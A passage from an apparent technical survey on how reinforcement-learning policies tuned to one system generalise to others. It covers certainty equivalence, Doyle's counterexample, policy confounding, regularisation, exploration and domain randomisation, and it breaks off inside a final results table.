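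Usually $A$ and $B$ are unknown. The simplest approach, called certainty equivalence, is to estimate them from data and compute the best gain as if the estimates were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that if the estimates are off by at most a small $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy's cost exceeds that of the best policy by at most $C\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ depends on the system. This is because the error in the gain is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near its minimum the cost grows with the square of that error, as the penalty for a wrong stock level did.

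This is good evidence for tuning. An earlier robust method, which allows for errors in the model, had a bound on extra cost proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ samples, so the extra cost of certainty equivalence shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

#### When the estimate is not good enough

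The result only holds once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs a much more accurate estimate than the robust method before it is guaranteed to keep the system stable. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example with a single number as the state:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost per step} = x_t^2 + 1000\,u_t^2$$

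Without control, deviations grow by 5% per step. The objective penalizes control effort heavily, so the best controller corrects only as much as necessary. Suppose the engineer has to estimate the coefficient 1.05 but knows everything else. The table shows how a controller tuned to each estimate performs on the true system. The row for 1.01 is from the paper, and the other rows follow from the standard LQR formula.

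| Estimated coefficient | Gain | Extra cost on the true system |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.042 | unbounded |
| 1.02 | −0.056 | 193% |
| 1.03 | −0.072 | 26% |
| 1.04 | −0.089 | 3.9% |
| 1.05 | −0.106 | none |
| 1.06 | −0.124 | 2.2% |
| 1.09 | −0.177 | 21% |

An estimate within 0.01 of the truth adds very little to the loss. At 1.01, however, the controller multiplies each deviation by about 1.008, so deviations keep growing and the loss has no limit. An equally large error in the other direction adds only 21%. As in the stock example, it is better to err in the direction that adds less loss.

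Designing a controller to tolerate too wide a range of systems also worsens its performance. A controller tuned to a coefficient of 1.8 would keep the system stable for any true value from 0.3 to 1.8, but at 1.05 its cost would be about 14 times the minimum.

Fujinami and colleagues compared certainty equivalence with two methods that allow for error in the estimated system. Domain randomisation minimised the average cost over a region of plausible systems, and robust control minimised the worst loss in that region, which shrank as data accumulated. They proved that domain randomisation eventually matches certainty equivalence, which achieves the best possible rate of improvement. They also proved that the loss under robust control falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the amount of data, though their bound for it is larger.

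In simulations of a system with three state variables, repeated with 500 random seeds, both forms of hedging stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomisation caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust control improved more slowly. Domain randomisation also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce. Hedging is therefore useful mainly while the estimate is poor. Once there is enough data, a spread of zero around the estimate gives the best bound in the proof. These results assume that the true system is linear and very probably lies in the region, which an engineer can't take for granted with a robot.

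### Doyle's counterexample

An optimal controller can be unsafe even when its estimates are accurate. In the LQR problem in continuous time, the optimal controller remains stable if the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or any amount stronger. This tolerance is called the gain margin. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no similar guarantee when the controller has only noisy measurements and has to estimate the state from them, a problem known as linear quadratic Gaussian control (LQG).

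His counterexample has two state variables, one control input and one noisy measurement. The controller is optimal if the actuator has exactly the assumed strength. If its real strength is $m$ times the assumed one, a necessary condition for stability is

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}, \quad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the intensity of the noise that disturbs the system, and $q$ is the weight on deviations relative to control effort. With both equal to 1, an actuator about 6% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. With both near 100 million, an increase of one part in 100 million is enough. A second condition limits how much weaker the actuator can be. Doyle notes that engineers often raised these two settings to try to make a controller less sensitive, but in this example, raising them makes it more fragile.

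Doyle's example is consistent with the quadratic result of Mania and colleagues, which also covers LQG. For any one system, the quadratic result applies once the error is small enough, but the required error can be extremely small, and Doyle's example shows that no single margin works for all systems. Mania and colleagues make the same point. The simulation lemma is also consistent with Doyle's example, because the lemma assumes bounded rewards and the cost of an unstable system has no bound.

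An optimal controller can thus be right for its system and still be unusable, since no real actuator matches its model to one part in 100 million. Doyle concluded that engineers must check the margins of each design. A defender of tuning can accept this, but it means a policy's score on its own system isn't enough to justify using it, even if the engineer expects the system to stay almost the same.

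### Policy confounding

The tuned policies discussed so far are based on a correct or nearly correct account of the system, but a trained policy can also be optimal in its own system while relying on something that is false there. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding, which happens when a policy's own behaviour creates a regularity that would disappear if it behaved differently.

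The main example is a small maze with a green and a purple goal. A signal at the start shows which goal is correct. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. It sees the signal only once but can remember it. Once it has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can ignore the remembered signal without losing reward, because its position reveals what the signal was.

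The researchers then tested the agent in a maze with ice in the middle, which pushed it from one path to the other, and it headed for the wrong goal. Its rule, "if on the upper path, go to green", was correct on every route it normally took, but nothing in the maze links the upper path to the green goal. In causal inference terms, seeing the agent on the upper path reveals the signal only if the agent wasn't placed there.

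The ice changes the dynamics and so creates a different system, but the agent would have failed in the same way in the original maze if it had crossed from one path to the other. Suau and colleagues therefore distinguish failure on unfamiliar trajectories from failure on an unfamiliar system. They also show that the problem doesn't depend on memory. In a second maze, the agent could see its full position, but its best route never entered the bottom row, so it learned to ignore the part of the observation that shows the row. It failed when a diversion forced it into that row.

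They compared PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, with DQN, which also learns from a stored record of older experience. In all three of their mazes, PPO's score on the altered version rose at first and then fell as the policy settled on one route. DQN stayed optimal in both versions. When they cut its record from 100,000 to 10,000 experiences in the icy maze, its score on the altered version fell too, because the record then covered little besides the latest route. Continued exploration prevented the decline, as did replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones, though random noise was not enough in one of the other mazes. These are toy problems, and the paper does not establish how common the effect is in realistic ones. It connects the effect to earlier findings, including the agents that relied on the timer in *Sonic*.

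This weakens the claim that a tuned policy has fitted the true structure of its system. A high return from the usual starting states only shows that the policy acts well in the states it visits. The claim is better supported when someone has computed the best action for every state from a known model, as with the stock level. It is weaker for a neural network trained on its own experience, which can ignore any information it doesn't need on its usual route.

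### The Indoor-Training Effect

If a tuned policy is right for its own system, training on the target system should give the best results there. In MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, the researcher Spandan Madan calls this the usual rule of thumb. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports cases where the rule fails. The effect is named by analogy with tennis, where a player may learn the basic strokes better indoors than in the wind.

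The researchers built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout by changing the layouts, the behaviour of the ghosts or the opponent's paddle, and the amount of noise. To add noise, they computed the game's transition probabilities and changed them by random amounts, so that a ghost might occasionally jump to another square. One group of agents trained on the noisy game and another on the noise-free game, and both groups were tested on the noisy game. The main experiments used two tabular methods, Q-learning and SARSA, which store a separate value for each state and action. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

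In several variants, the agents trained on the noise-free game scored higher on the noisy game than the agents trained on the noisy game itself. This also happened in some variants with more meaningful changes, such as training with ghosts that move at random and testing with ghosts that teleport. In some Pac-Man variants, however, the agents trained on the test game scored higher. The appendix reports consistent results for DQN on Pac-Man, with 10,000 episodes and 50 agents.

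By definition, no policy can outscore the best policy for the noisy game when played in that game, so the agents that trained on it must have fallen short of the best policy. Bono and colleagues suggest this when they describe the benefit as more efficient learning. They report scores at convergence, but a flat learning curve doesn't show that an agent has found the best policy. With a constant learning rate, the estimated values keep shifting with each random outcome, and noise makes the shifts larger.

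In the stock example, training on the wrong system can give a better policy than training on a few observations from the right one. With ten recorded demands, the quiet shop paid 5.45 per period on average. If it had no records but knew the exact best level for a slightly different system, where demand runs from 0 to 8.5, it would stock 7.65 and pay 5.41. The small mismatch adds less cost than the sampling error from ten observations. With 99 observations, the shop would pay 4.54, so its own records would give the better policy.

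The noisy game may also not be a single system. According to the paper, the noise is "randomly chosen before each game". If that means before each episode, the agents trained on the noisy game were learning a broad policy for a family of systems, while the others trained on the system at the centre of that family. The experiment would then partly compare broad training with tuned training on a fixed budget, and the tuned agents sometimes did better.

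To explain when the effect occurs, Bono and colleagues measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two kinds of agent had explored. On average, this share was higher in the variants where agents trained on the noisy target game did better. This is consistent with the idea that noise-free training works only when it covers the situations that matter in the noisy game.

The paper's correlations seem to contradict its group averages and conclusion. It defines the reward gap as the noise-free agents' score minus the target-trained agents' score, and reports a correlation between this gap and the difference in exploration of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. Taken literally, this means the noise-free agents did relatively better when the two groups explored more differently, whereas the group averages and conclusion imply a negative correlation. The most likely explanation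 is that the definition reverses the subtraction, in which case the correlations agree with the rest of the paper.

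## Whether regularisation and other remedies close the gap

If the gap is ordinary overfitting, the methods that limit overfitting in supervised learning should shrink it without adding more systems to the training set. These methods often work in games whose levels differ mainly in layout and appearance. They are less reliable when the physics changes, and a theorem from 2021 helps to explain why. Reinforcement learning also has remedies that supervised learning lacks, because an agent influences the data it learns from.

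### What each tool does to a policy

The policies in these experiments are neural networks, which pass an observation through several layers of adjustable weights.

- A weight penalty is L2 regularisation applied to the network's weights $\theta_i$, with $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$ as the added term. Every training step then shrinks each weight slightly, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up. The policy's actions tend to change less sharply with small changes in the observation.
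- Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero during training, so the policy can't depend on one particular combination of them.
- Data augmentation alters the observation in ways that should leave the best action unchanged. For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals in a layer by their mean and spread in the current batch of observations. These statistics vary from batch to batch, which adds noise.
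- An entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable actions, works on the behaviour directly and also leads the agent into states that a more settled policy would skip.

A weight penalty applies equally to useful and misleading features. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the policy receives $o_1 = s$ and $o_2 = c\,s$ and should choose $-s$. Suppose its action is $a = -(w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2)$. If $c = 1$ in every training system, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and the penalty is smallest when both are one half, which is the policy that fails when $c = -1$. Dropout on the inputs also favours equal weights. Data augmentation that flips the sign of $o_2$ at random gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, which is correct for every $c$, but only someone who already knew that $o_2$ was misleading would think of flipping it.

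A penalty can even undo part of what the policy learns from the data. Suppose one training system in ten has $c = -1$, which is enough to fix the failure when there is no penalty. If $s$ has variance 1 and the loss is half the mean squared error, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ moves the weights to about 0.81 and 0.14. The action is then 95% of the right size where $c = 1$ and only 67% where $c = -1$.

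### CoinRun's regulariser tests

In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues tried all five tools on CoinRun, and also tried replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. They used the deeper of their two main networks and a fixed set of 500 levels. Without extra regularisation, the gap for this setup was about 19 points.

Among weight penalties up to 0.00025 and dropout rates up to 0.25, the best values were 0.0001 and 0.1. Both methods noticeably narrowed the gap, the weight penalty by more. Data augmentation and batch normalisation also raised the test score. Adding random actions and raising the entropy bonus above the usual 0.01 helped most, with similar gains. Agents trained with either of these two methods learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million steps, compared with 256 million for the weight penalty. The comparison between methods is therefore not quite even.

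Combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation gave only a slightly better test score than the best of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the three address similar causes. They had little success combining random actions or a high entropy bonus with the other methods, and they didn't know why. They also expected randomness to help less in games that are already random. Uniform randomness can also make results worse, as in the tree of left-or-right choices.

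### Selective noise injection

Later that year, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) got a different result in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*. They also trained on 500 CoinRun levels, and all the agents in their main comparison used a weight penalty and data augmentation. Adding dropout lowered the test score, and adding batch normalisation lowered it most, although batch normalisation with a weight penalty and data augmentation had been the best combination in the earlier tests. Igl and colleagues tested only on levels of the highest difficulty, which may explain some of the disagreement.

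Unlike a supervised model, a policy produces its own training data, and Igl and colleagues argue that noise in the network can do harm in three places:

1. While the agent collects experience, noise can cause a bad action that ends the episode early, so the agent never sees the later rewards.
2. PPO reuses experience by weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that took it. If the noise differs between the two, the ratio jumps about.
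3. The network's estimates of future reward become noisy, and every update depends on them.

Selective noise injection switches the noise off wherever it isn't needed for regularisation. The agent collects experience and estimates future reward without noise, and then updates the policy with a mixture of two gradients:

$$G = \lambda\, G_{\text{noise off}} + (1-\lambda)\, G_{\text{noise on}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The first gradient is steadier, and the second keeps the regularising effect. The method reduced the harm from dropout but did not remove it. It worked best with an information bottleneck, which makes the network compress each observation into a short, noisy code and penalises the information the code retains. Combining the bottleneck with selective noise injection gave the best test scores on CoinRun. Without the weight penalty and augmentation, the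 bottleneck sped up early learning, but the test score declined as training continued.

The same combination did well in a grid world that generates a new layout of rooms for every episode. It solved 43% of the layouts with two rooms and 21% of those with three. The other fully trained agents solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. This grid world has no fixed training set to overfit, so the regulariser was helping the agent to learn the task. A higher test score therefore doesn't always mean a smaller gap between training and test performance.

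### When the physics changes

CoinRun's levels all follow the same physics. In *Regularized Parameter Uncertainty for Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Moure, Cheng and colleagues tested similar tools on simulated machines whose physics they changed after training. For example, they varied the length and mass of a pole balanced on a cart, and the shin length, joint damping and ground friction of a four-legged robot. The table gives average scores across the values they tried.

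| Regulariser | Cart and pole | Two-link arm | Four-legged robot | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 530 | 161 | 671 | 213 |
| Dropout | 598 | 149 | 714 | 181 |
| Weight penalty | 643 | 214 | 702 | 211 |
| Entropy bonus | 662 | 145 | 540 | 301 |
| Noisy weights (their method) | 670 | 422 | 750 | 311 |

An entropy bonus raised the two-legged robot's score by 41% but lowered the four-legged robot's by 19%, so a regulariser can help with one machine and hurt with another. The weight penalty was safer, raising three scores and leaving one practically unchanged. Moure and colleagues' own method makes each weight random and penalises a mean that is too large relative to its spread, which stops training from removing the noise. The network that estimates future reward has no such noise, which fits Igl and colleagues' diagnosis. The scores are averages that rise with better learning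 as well as better transfer, so they don't show on their own whether the gap narrowed.

### Regularisation as protection against particular changes

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that using certain regularisers is equivalent to optimising a policy for the worst case in a specific set of systems.

The argument is simplest for a single state. Let $r_0(a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in the training system, and suppose that the real reward is $r_0(a) + x(a)$, where the list of changes $x$ can be anything in a set $X$. The lowest expected reward for a policy $\pi$ is

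$$\min_{x \in X} \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r_0(a) + x(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r_0(a) - \max_{x \in X} \sum_a -\pi(a)\, x(a)$$

The last term depends on the policy and the set but not on the training rewards, so it is a regulariser. If $X$ contains every list of changes with Euclidean length at most $\alpha$, the term equals $\alpha\lVert\pi\rVert$, where $\lVert\pi\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_a \pi(a)^2}$. The term is largest for a policy that always takes the same action and smallest for one that chooses every action with equal probability. The theorem extends the result to whole episodes, provided the rewards can change independently in each state. Maximising the regularised return in the training system then also maximises the worst return over the set.

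For example, suppose that two actions earn 1 and 0.8, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Always taking the better action earns 1 in the training system but only 0.5 under the most harmful change in rewards. The regularised optimum takes that action about 65% of the time, which lowers earnings in the training system to 0.93 but raises them in the worst case to 0.56.

An entropy bonus also has an equivalent set, which contains every change that adds at least $\ln(1/\pi(a))$ to the reward for action $a$. The reward rises by at least 0.11 for an action that the policy takes 90% of the time, and by at least 2.30 for one that it takes 10% of the time. Because the set depends on the policy and contains only increases, it is hard to interpret as a list of things that could go wrong.

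Changes in dynamics need a different penalty. If the transition probabilities in each state can change by a list of length up to $\beta$, the full penalty is

$$\lVert\pi\rVert\,\big(\alpha + \gamma\beta\lVert v\rVert\big)$$

where $v$ lists the policy's worst-case return from each state. A bad transition matters more when there is more future reward to lose, and a penalty on the policy alone ignores this. Derman and colleagues conclude that ordinary policy regularisation covers uncertain rewards but not uncertain dynamics. They note that Eysenbach and Levine had linked entropy bonuses to changes in dynamics as well, but only for specific sets. This may be why the entropy bonus gave such uneven results on the simulated machines.

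The practical benefit is speed. On a grid of 25 squares, computing a policy's worst-case return took 54.8 seconds by the usual method and 0.02 seconds with the regulariser, and the two results matched. But the convergence guarantee holds only for small changes in dynamics. With 100 states, $\beta$ must be below about 0.011 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and below about 0.001 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The set also includes changes after which the probabilities no longer sum to 1, so the penalty guards against some systems that can't exist. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a follow-up, lists only four earlier works on the link between robustness and regularisation in reinforcement learning, although the link is well established in supervised learning.

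A regulariser thus helps only when the test system differs from the training system in a way the regulariser protects against. A different demand pattern at the traffic lights changes the dynamics greatly, and a standard weight penalty or entropy bonus contains no information about that change.

### Mutual distillation

More recent regularisers make clearer assumptions about what will change. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Convergence*, trained two agents side by side on 500 levels of each Procgen game. Each agent collects its own experience and pays a penalty for disagreeing with the other:

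$$L(\pi_1) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_1) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1)$$

The second agent's loss has the same form, with the two agents' roles swapped. LEEP used a similar penalty, but its agents trained on different samples of levels. Here the agents differ only in their random starting weights and the experience that follows. The idea is that an agent that relies on the background colour will disagree with one that doesn't, and the penalty will push them towards features that work for both.

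Test scores rose across the Procgen games, by amounts that depended on the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$. In BigFish, the test score was 0.3 without the penalty, 9.9 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 16.1 at $\alpha = 1$ and 7.7 at $\alpha = 10$. Because a pair of agents uses more computation and sees more of the game than a single agent, Xie and colleagues also tested a single PPO agent with twice the network size, batch size and experience. It still did worse than the pair on new levels. In FruitBot, it nearly matched the pair's training score but fell well short on new levels, which is good evidence that training the pair narrows the gap and doesn't just speed up learning. When they applied the penalty to a different algorithm, scores rose in three of four games. FruitBot's score fell from 2.3 to 1.1, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

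The supporting theory assumes that all the systems share the same states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in how they look. Even then, if a background colour appeared with the same action in all 500 levels, both agents could learn a false rule based on the colour and agree on it.

### Pessimism in offline training

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on fixed records, tends to overestimate the value of actions that the records don't contain, because no experience corrects the estimate. Most methods therefore lower the estimated values, an approach called pessimism. Many researchers have worried that too much pessimism harms generalisation.

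Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the structure of the pessimism matters more than the amount. They tested this on the robot arm from the earlier work on distilled policies, training with the shoulder at four positions 90 degrees apart around the target and testing with it anywhere on that circle. They trained a network on values that they had lowered either in the same way at all four positions (symmetric) or in different ways (asymmetric). The table gives average returns, where 1 is practically perfect.

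| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism did no harm even when it was ten times the highest possible return. Increasing it helped at first, probably because lowering the values of poor actions makes the best action easier to distinguish. With asymmetric pessimism, the test return dropped to 0.68 while the training return was still perfect, so the training return did not reveal the drop.

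They also prove a version of this for infinitely wide networks. Symmetric pessimism of any size leads to optimal test performance with high probability, as long as the best action keeps a sufficient lead over the others. In some problems, much milder but asymmetric pessimism is certain to do worse.

Real records are rarely symmetric, so Weltevrede and colleagues also trained on records from a single shoulder position and used data augmentation to supply the missing rotations. With records of mixed quality, the test return was 0.34 without augmentation, 0.68 when they added rotated copies to the training data, and 0.96 when they instead penalised any difference between the network's outputs for the original and rotated observations. With expert records the three figures were 0.49, 0.94 and 0.98, so the choice between the two methods mattered much less. The study covers only one simple task,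 and both methods require knowing in advance how the systems are related, as the researchers did here.

### Exploring more during training

A policy can also fail because it never learned what to do in certain states. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) show this on a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent starts in one corner and the goal is in an adjacent corner. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. It stores a separate value for every square and action, so there is no network to regularise.

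They compared two ways of exploring. One takes a random action with a fixed probability. The other favours actions it has rarely tried, by choosing the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return, $t$ counts all steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Both agents quickly became optimal from the training corner. From the test corner, the second reliably found the best route, while the first did much worse and varied widely between runs. Once the first agent had a good route along the edge, it seldom visited the rest of the grid. In a single fixed system, knowledge of those squares would have been useless.

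Counting visits doesn't work in games with image inputs, where the agent hardly ever sees the same image twice. Jiang and colleagues' method for these games, EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), uses several predictors, each of which estimates a range of possible returns. EDE explores where these estimates differ, such as when one predictor estimates a return of 2 for an action and another estimates 8, because the difference comes from a lack of data. If every predictor estimates that the action earns either 0 or 10, the uncertainty comes from chance or from a hidden context, and more data won't remove it. Among methods that derive their policy from estimated returns, EDE was the first to do well on Procgen.

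Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, explain why exploration can also help in systems the agent could never have reached in training. In their example, the agent walks to the centre of a cross from one of four arms, and the background colour depends on the starting arm. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right direction, so the policy can learn to follow the colour. If the agent first wanders onto other arms, it sees each colour paired with every direction, and following the colour no longer works. Exploration then acts like data augmentation, but nobody has to specify which features are irrelevant.

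Weltevrede and colleagues' algorithm begins each episode with an exploration phase of random length and trains the main policy only on what follows. In the cross, it learned more slowly than PPO, reached a similar training score, and did much better with new colours. On Procgen, there was no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, a possible gain in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and a possible loss in Chaser and Ninja. The team suspects its exploring agent did not find enough new states. BigFish and Plunder are also games where learning to ignore irrelevant features had helped more than exploring at test time did, which fits the idea that exploration in training works as augmentation.

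### Keeping varied experience

Exploration only helps if the agent keeps learning from what it finds. In a 2023 study of replay, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents in a small world of four connected rooms, with 40 starting situations and a replay memory large enough to hold all 500,000 training steps. The agents reduced their share of random actions over periods ranging from 50,000 to 500,000 steps. Slower reduction left more varied experience in memory.

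The agents with more varied experience acted optimally in a larger share of the states they could reach, though their training return hardly changed. They also did better from new starting positions in the same rooms and in rooms with a new layout. *Explore-Go* points out that a policy could score perfectly in the same rooms by memorising the right action for every reachable state, so the improvement there doesn't require generalisation in the usual sense. Doing better in new layouts does require it, and the 2023 study suggests that varied experience gave the network more useful internal features.

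### What the remedies leave

These remedies address two parts of the gap. Weight penalties, augmentation and mutual distillation can reduce a policy's reliance on accidental features, and exploration and varied replay also train it on states it had not learned to handle. When the remedies succeeded, training return seldom fell, because one policy could do well on both the training and test systems. The clearest fall in training return, from 1.00 to 0.51 under strong asymmetric pessimism, came with a worse test return.

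No single stock level suits both quiet and busy demand. A regularisation penalty would raise the shop's level from 9 only if the changes it protects against included something like the busy system, and the higher level would then cost more in the quiet system. Exploration doesn't help, because the shop's orders can't make quiet customers ask for 20 units.

The traffic controller is an intermediate case. By holding back green time, it could build up long eastbound queues in training and learn to clear them. But eastbound cars would still arrive at the training rate, so it would not learn how quickly the queues return when demand is higher.

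## What training on a range of systems costs and gains

The direct way to prepare a traffic controller for heavier demand is to include heavier demand in its training. The resulting broad policy performs worse on individual systems than policies tuned to them. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the best actions differ between systems, but a better training procedure could recover the rest.

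The unavoidable part can be written as a formula. Suppose that system $c$ turns up with probability $p(c)$. The first term below is the average return from using the best policy for each system, and the second is the average return of the best single policy:

$$\text{price of breadth} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_\pi J_{M_c}(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[J_{M_c}(\pi)\Big]$$

A single policy trained on a range of systems can never do better on average than using the best policy for each system. It does equally well only if one policy is optimal in every system that can occur and training finds that policy. In the stock example at equal odds, where no single stock level suits both systems, the gap was 3.75 per period.

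### Average return and worst-case return

A designer who wants one policy for a set of systems $C$ has to decide what it should maximise. The two usual choices are the average return and the worst-case return:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[J_{M_c}(\pi)\big], \qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{c \in C} J_{M_c}(\pi)$$

They treat a rare, hard system very differently. Suppose that a walking robot meets an icy floor 2% of the time and can use either of two gaits, with these invented returns:

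| Gait | Dry floor | Icy floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Careful | 7 | 6 | 6.98 | 6 |

The fast gait has the higher average return, and would until ice made up a third of all floors, but the careful gait has the better worst case however rare ice is. Conditional value at risk is a compromise that averages the return over only the worst few per cent of systems. Over the worst 5%, the fast gait averages 6.0 and the careful one 6.6, but over the worst 10% the fast gait is ahead, with 8.0 against 6.8.

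Optimizing for the worst case works poorly when the set includes a system that no policy can handle. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which. One cabinet is easy to reach, one is harder and one is locked. Suppose trying earns 3, 1 and −5 respectively, and not trying earns 0. The best policy under the worst-case objective is then never to try, even if the bowl is almost never in the locked cabinet. If the other two cabinets are equally likely, trying earns more on average than not trying as long as the chance of the locked one is below about 29%.

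Training for the best average performance across systems doesn't prevent bad policies when many of those systems are impossible to solve. Lanier and colleagues built a small grid surrounded by lava, with a hidden goal that could be on the grid or in the lava. The policy received a penalty of 1 for each step without reaching the goal, for up to 20 steps, and a penalty of 15 for entering the lava, which ended the episode. Most of the possible goals were in the lava, so searching for them was useless. Policies trained for the average and for the worst case both learned to jump straight into the lava.

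Their remedy keeps the worst-case objective but leaves out any system in which even the best policy scores below a chosen threshold. In the bowl example, a threshold of 1 removes the locked cabinet, so the robot should always try. To find out which systems pass, the method trains a separate policy on each candidate, which takes a lot of computation. On three simulated robots subjected to random pushes, the method gave good worst-case returns over the systems that passed at every threshold tested, while plain averaging did so only in some cases.

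### Domain randomisation step by step

Domain randomisation is the usual way to train for the average. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, describe the standard version:

1. The designer chooses which system statistics to vary, such as friction or motor strength, and sets a lowest and a highest value for each.
2. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a value from each range, with all values equally likely, and sets up the simulator accordingly.
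3. The policy acts in that system until the episode ends. It receives the usual observations but not the drawn values.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the rewards, as it would for a single system.
5. After many such episodes, the engineer runs the policy on the real system with no further training, hoping that it behaves like one more draw from the ranges.

Drawing every parameter value with equal probability is simple but can waste training. Mehta and colleagues show this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly. They varied its engine strength, normally 13, from 8 to 20. Weaker engines make landing harder, and below 7.5 it is impossible. A policy trained only at 13 failed with weak engines, and so did one trained on the whole range. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well across the whole range, including strengths outside its training range.

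One policy could therefore handle nearly all the engines with little loss of performance. Uniform training did not find that policy, probably because only a quarter of its episodes had engines between 8 and 11. A single policy could work because skill with a weak engine carries over to a strong one. Skill does not carry over this way in the stock example, where a shop that trained only on busy demand would overstock in the quiet system.

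Usually nobody knows in advance which systems are hard. Active domain randomisation, proposed by Mehta and colleagues, trains a sampler to choose which systems the policy trains on. Another network learns to tell whether a recorded episode came from the normal system or an altered one. The sampler is rewarded for choosing systems where the difference is easy to spot, since the policy is probably doing badly there. On the landing task, the sampler shifted to strong engines when the policy did badly on them, then to weak engines, and the final policy performed almost as well as the one trained on the handpicked range.

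The advantage also appeared on a simulated arm that pushes a puck. In about a quarter of the training systems, the puck kept sliding after a push, which made the task harder. The policy trained with uniform sampling lost good behaviour it had learned early on. Mehta and colleagues also transferred five policies from each method to real robot arms, and those trained with uniform sampling again performed unpredictably.

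### Robustness and precision

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns students that wider randomisation is not always better. A policy trained across very different dynamics may choose actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave conservatively even on the nominal robot, which matches the designer's best measurements. The policy then loses precision on tasks that need fast, accurate motion. Lee advises measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising only over the remaining uncertainty and leaving out implausible combinations of values.

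These are lecture notes and give no measurements, but a short calculation supports the advice. Suppose that a policy has one adjustable number $\theta$, that its best value in system $c$ is $\theta_c$, and that missing this value costs $h(\theta - \theta_c)^2$. The best single choice is the mean of the $\theta_c$, and the price of breadth is $h$ times their variance. If the best values are spread evenly over an interval of width $w$,

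$$\text{price of breadth} = \frac{h w^2}{12}$$

Halving the range therefore cuts the loss in performance to a quarter. In this model, the nominal robot loses nothing when the range is centred on it, because the mean is already its best value. It loses precision if the range is off-centre or if, as in the stock example, errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other.

#### Two studies of simulated robots

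Two studies compared domain randomisation with ordinary training on simulated robots, using PPO for both. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues varied torso mass and whole-body friction. They tested the policies on the same range and on eight held-out systems, in which some body parts had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest.

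*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* multiplied two physical properties of each robot by factors from 0.1 to 3. It trained the tuned policy on only the default system and the broad policy on 26 systems, then tested both on 100 unseen systems. The table gives each policy's average return, with the tuned policy first.

| Robot | 2020, training range | 2020, held-out systems | 2026, unseen systems |
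|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | not tested | not tested | 527 → 907 (+72%) |
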